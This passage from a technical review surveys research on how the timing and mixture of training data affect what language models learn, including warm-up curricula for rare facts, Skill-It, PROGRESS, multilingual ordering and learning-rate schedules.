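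Once the plateau ends, uniform data is better, because average accuracy then depends on the people the model learns most slowly. A mild power law is a relatively small disadvantage at this stage. With 64,000 people and s = 0.7, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest, but the rarest still appears nearly a third as often as under uniform data. The best fixed exponent was higher when training was shorter or there were more people, since the plateau then took up more of the run.

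Changing the data during training avoids this compromise. In the "warm-up" version, the model trained first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. It learned more facts than with the best fixed power law, and the gain was particularly large when there were many people. With 128,000 people and a run with only about 16 biographies per person, it reached 94.9% accuracy.

The researchers tested whether leaving some people out of the training data entirely would have worked as well. A model trained throughout on 83,000 people learned 97.7% of their facts, which is only 63.3% of the facts about all 128,000. Easier examples can't explain the gain either, because every biography is equally difficult.

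Total exposure is harder to rule out as an explanation, because people in the initial subset appear more often over the whole run. A fixed mixture that favors one group throughout training creates a similar imbalance without changing the mixture partway. It helped about as much as a power law, which is less than the warm-up helped. This suggests that timing matters, although the comparison doesn't match the number of exposures for each person.

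Most of these results come from a single run per setting, and the training data contained only biographies. In ordinary text, different skills may plateau at different times, so no single warm-up would suit them all. The researchers suggest using synthetic data for the warm-up, because the final model doesn't retain facts from before the plateau ends.

### Two equally difficult tasks

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) compares balanced and changing mixtures of two copying tasks. Each input contains four strings of five symbols, each followed by its label, and then a fifth string that the model has to label. In one task the label is the first symbol of the string, and in the other it is the last. The model has to infer the task from the four examples.

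The main curriculum started with 90% copy-last and 10% copy-first examples, then gradually moved to equal shares. The table shows how many small transformers learned both tasks well enough to label new strings.

| Copy-last : copy-first | Training sequences | Runs that learned both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 throughout | 20,000, repeated | 22 of 100 |
| 90:10, moving to 50:50 | 20,000, repeated | 100 of 100 |
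| 10:90, moving to 50:50 | 20,000, repeated | 30 of 30 |
| 85:15 throughout | 20,000, repeated | 5 of 5 |
| 15:85 throughout | 20,000, repeated | 5 of 5 |
| 50:50 throughout | new in each pass | 0 of 20 |
| 90:10, moving to 50:50 | new in each pass | 19 of 20 |

Most models trained on the balanced mixture learned to copy either the first or the last symbol but not to work out from the examples which one to copy. They then reduced their training loss by memorizing sequences.

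The curriculum worked whichever task came first, so its advantage doesn't come from putting the easier task first. More exposure to the rarer task can't explain it either. Over the whole run, copy-first made up about a third of the examples in the main curriculum, compared with half in the balanced mixture, yet the models learned it more reliably with the curriculum. The last two rows of the table show that the advantage doesn't depend on repeating the same sequences.

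The most informative controls kept the mixture fixed at 85:15 or 15:85. These also worked, so a model can benefit from imbalance even if the mixture never changes. In this experiment, gradually balancing the mixture mainly made learning faster. An uneven mixture makes the model learn one task before the other, which Bruijns and colleagues call an implicit curriculum. Power-law data may work in a similar way.

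Learning the tasks one after the other also changed how the models carried them out. The researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, which removes any information specific to the input. In models trained with the curriculum, this cut accuracy on copy-first to 2% but left copy-last at 99%. In the balanced models that had learned both tasks, accuracy fell to about 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, which suggests that both tasks relied on the same components.

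This affected later training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks, the balanced models also began to refuse the other, while the curriculum models mostly didn't. If separate components have the same effect in larger models, a curriculum could protect a skill from interference as well as help the model learn it.

A second experiment matched total exposure exactly. The researchers trained models on short profiles of invented people that were supposed to follow rules, such as that anyone named Alice is a builder. Profiles that broke a rule averaged 40% of the pretraining data, either as a constant share or as a share that rose from 5% to 80%. All the models then trained only on profiles that followed the rules.

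Afterwards, both groups broke almost no rules when they generated profiles freely. But when prompts tested a rule directly, models that had started with mostly rule-following profiles broke fewer rules. The opposite schedule, from 80% down to 5%, did not help in this way, so the difference came from timing. However, the two kinds of profile contradict each other, which isn't generally true of rare and common skills.

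### Letting the model's progress set the mixture

A fixed schedule requires someone to decide in advance when to change the data. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* introduces an algorithm that makes this decision during training. It first estimates which skills help the model learn which others:

1. For each pair of skills, train one model on the second skill alone and another on an equal mixture of both, for the same number of steps. If the mixture gives a lower loss on the second skill, record a link from the first skill to the second.
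2. Start with a mixture that favors skills with strong links to others.
3. Train for one round, then measure the loss on every skill.
4. Update the mixture and repeat from step 3.

Step 1 needs a number of training runs proportional to the square of the number of skills. A cheaper version trains briefly on each skill and records which other losses fall. In step 4, the share of skill i is proportional to

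e^(η(Aᵢ₁L₁ + Aᵢ₂L₂ + …))

where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from skill i to skill j, Lⱼ is the current loss on skill j, and η controls how strongly the mixture reacts. In practice, the algorithm adds up the losses from the last few rounds.

Suppose skill 1 helps skill 2 at half strength, each skill helps itself at full strength, and η = 1. If both losses are 0.7, skill 1 gets 59% of the data in the next round. Once the model has mastered skill 1, with skill 1's loss at zero and skill 2's still at 0.7, skill 1's share falls to 41%. That share is still substantial because skill 1 helps with skill 2.

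One test of the algorithm used logic puzzles in which each variable copies or negates another. Each of the five skills is finding the value of one variable in the chain, from the first to the fifth. The table shows the average accuracy of a 125-million-parameter language model after further training on these puzzles.

| Training mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| original, imbalanced data | 62.9% |
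| skills in order, easiest first | 66.6% |
| skills in order, hardest first | 82.8% |
| equal shares throughout | 98.5% |
| Skill-It | 99.4% |

Nearly all of Skill-It's final gain came from giving the skills equal shares of the training data, which requires no curriculum. Changing the mixture during training mainly made learning faster. Halfway through, Skill-It was at least 9.9 percentage points ahead of every other method. Putting the easiest skills first didn't help much, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the algorithm's success well.

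The results on natural text are less clear. Skill-It chose a single mixture in both tests and kept it, so neither shows whether changing the mixture helps. In a test with 23 kinds of language task, equal shares lowered the average loss from 2.173 to 2.115, and Skill-It lowered it to 2.103. In the other test, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 billion more tokens of general text. It averaged 64.4% on eight benchmarks with Skill-It's mixture and 64.3% with equal shares of all sources.

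In one fine-tuning experiment, the target skill was writing questions in Spanish, which made up only 0.2% of a large collection of tasks. Training on an equal mixture of question writing and question answering in Spanish and English gave a 4.1% lower loss on this skill than training on it alone, although the model saw only a quarter as many examples of it. Skill-It, which changes the shares during training, gave a 5.3% lower loss than training on the skill alone. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing related skills, and a smaller part came from changing their shares.

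### Rewarding recent improvement

Skill-It gives more weight to skills with a high loss, even if the model isn't improving on them. PROGRESS, the method in *Learning What Matters* (Chandhok, Yang and colleagues, 2025), favors skills on which the model has recently improved. They use it to fine-tune models that answer questions about images.

PROGRESS sorts the training questions into about 1,000 groups with similar images and wording, and treats each group as a skill. At regular intervals, it calculates the relative improvement on each group,

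Δ = (accuracy now − accuracy before) / accuracy before

and then draws from each group with probability proportional to e^(Δ/τ), where a higher τ spreads the training more evenly. A group that has gone from 20% to 30% has Δ = 0.5, and one that has gone from 80% to 88% has Δ = 0.1. With τ = 1, the first gets about 1.5 times as many new examples as the second. One example in ten comes from a random draw, so that the model keeps trying other skills.

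A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a selected fifth of the data reached 98.8% of the performance of a model trained on all of it, averaged over 14 benchmarks. Training on a random fifth gave 95.0%. Choosing the groups with the lowest accuracy gave 88.5%, and choosing those with the highest gave 92.3%.

Chandhok and colleagues also trained a model on the examples that PROGRESS had selected, but in random order. Performance fell from 98.8% to 94.6%, about the same as with randomly selected examples. Because both models saw the same examples, this is one of the clearest demonstrations that when a model sees examples can matter, apart from which examples it sees. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of difficulty, because PROGRESS tends to teach easier skills first. For instance, the model's accuracy at counting objects didn't improve when it first saw many counting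 examples, but did improve after it had become better at recognizing whole scenes.

The method helped most with skills of low to moderate rarity and least with very common and very rare ones. The model had little left to gain on common skills, and it had too few examples of the rarest to learn from. Gains were small, for example, on questions about charts and questions in Chinese, which each made up about 1% of the data. The researchers estimated rarity by matching each training question to the benchmark it most resembled, so the measure is approximate.

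Favoring data on which the model has recently improved could also work poorly for rare skills. During a plateau like the one in the biography experiments, accuracy does not improve, so a method that measures only accuracy might reduce the share of the data that could end the plateau.

### Common languages first

A model trained on a fixed mixture may overfit to a language with little data long before it has finished learning one with a lot. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training first on the language with more data, then on a mixture of both.

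In one experiment, a model learned to translate English into French and Romanian from 40.9 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones. It trained on French alone for 400,000 steps, then on a mixture of both for another 50,000. The researchers compared this with training on a fixed mixture for all 450,000 steps, and tried a range of proportions of the two languages with each method. The two-stage method did better on Romanian than any fixed mixture, though with some loss on French.

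The two-stage model did better than the fixed mixture partly because of what it had already learned from French. Its short second stage also allowed a high share of Romanian without repeating the Romanian data as often. The best share of Romanian was 50% in the second stage and 40% in the fixed mixture, but because the second stage was short, the two-stage model saw only about a seventh as much Romanian over a full run. More exposure to Romanian therefore can't explain its advantage.

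Choi and colleagues tested other explanations. They reset the learning rate and the optimizer's running averages at the start of the second stage, but doing the same in the middle of a run on a fixed mixture didn't produce the gain. Increasing dropout to reduce overfitting helped less than the two-stage method. Training on Romanian alone in the second stage made the model forget French and also gave worse results on Romanian.

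Results were similar when Hindi replaced Romanian, although Hindi is less like French than Romanian is. But when both languages had plenty of data, as with French and Chinese, the two-stage method gave no improvement. The order therefore seems to matter mainly when a source is so small that a long run would repeat it too often. The researchers also report better results on smaller languages in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on five languages, where English had about 17,000 times as much text as Gaelic.

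That model is large for a test of this kind, but evidence from general pretraining remains limited. Bruijns and colleagues cite *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026) for the view that curricula can make language-model pretraining more efficient, but note that curricula have often failed and have not become an established part of training frontier models.

### Learning rates and late data

Most language-model training reduces the learning rate over time, so an example near the end changes the model less than it would have earlier. Under a common schedule that follows a cosine curve down to zero, the rate is at 15% of its peak after three-quarters of the run and 2.4% after nine-tenths. The last quarter contributes only 2.5% of the learning rate summed over all steps. A developer who saves rare material for the end may therefore leave the model little opportunity to learn from it, even if there are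 many examples.

When Choi and colleagues introduced a new language after the learning rate had fallen, the model learned it extremely slowly, so they reset the rate at the start of the second stage.

A low learning rate also slows forgetting, so the best point in training for rare data isn't obvious. Zucchet and colleagues divided their 64,000 people into groups and trained a model on one group after another. At first, each new group was easier to learn than the last, apparently because the model's attention patterns were improving. Near the end, the low learning rate made learning harder again. With eight groups, the final model remembered more about the seventh group than about the eighth.

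The learning rate can change which order is best. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best order for training a simple classifier on equal numbers of easy and hard examples, where the hard ones contained more irrelevant variation. With a constant learning rate and little or no penalty on large parameters, the best schedule was easy, then hard, then easy again. With a strong penalty, it was better to put the hard examples first.

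When the learning rate and the order of examples were optimized together, training on easy examples first was best in every case considered, and the best learning rate dropped sharply when training switched to hard ones. Every schedule used the same numbers of easy and hard examples, so the differences came entirely from timing. The theory covers difficulty rather than rarity, but it shows that a comparison of two data orders under one learning-rate schedule may not hold under another.

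Late training on rare facts also works better if the model has seen them before. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 8,000 people who appeared frequently and 120,000 who appeared an eighth as often, which left its accuracy on the rarer group at about 50%. Further training on that group raised this to nearly 70% without a sudden loss of earlier knowledge. The improvement required extra exposure, so it isn't evidence that late examples are better than early ones. When they fine-tuned models on entirely new people, accuracy on the original group collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing in biographies of the original group prevented only part of this loss.
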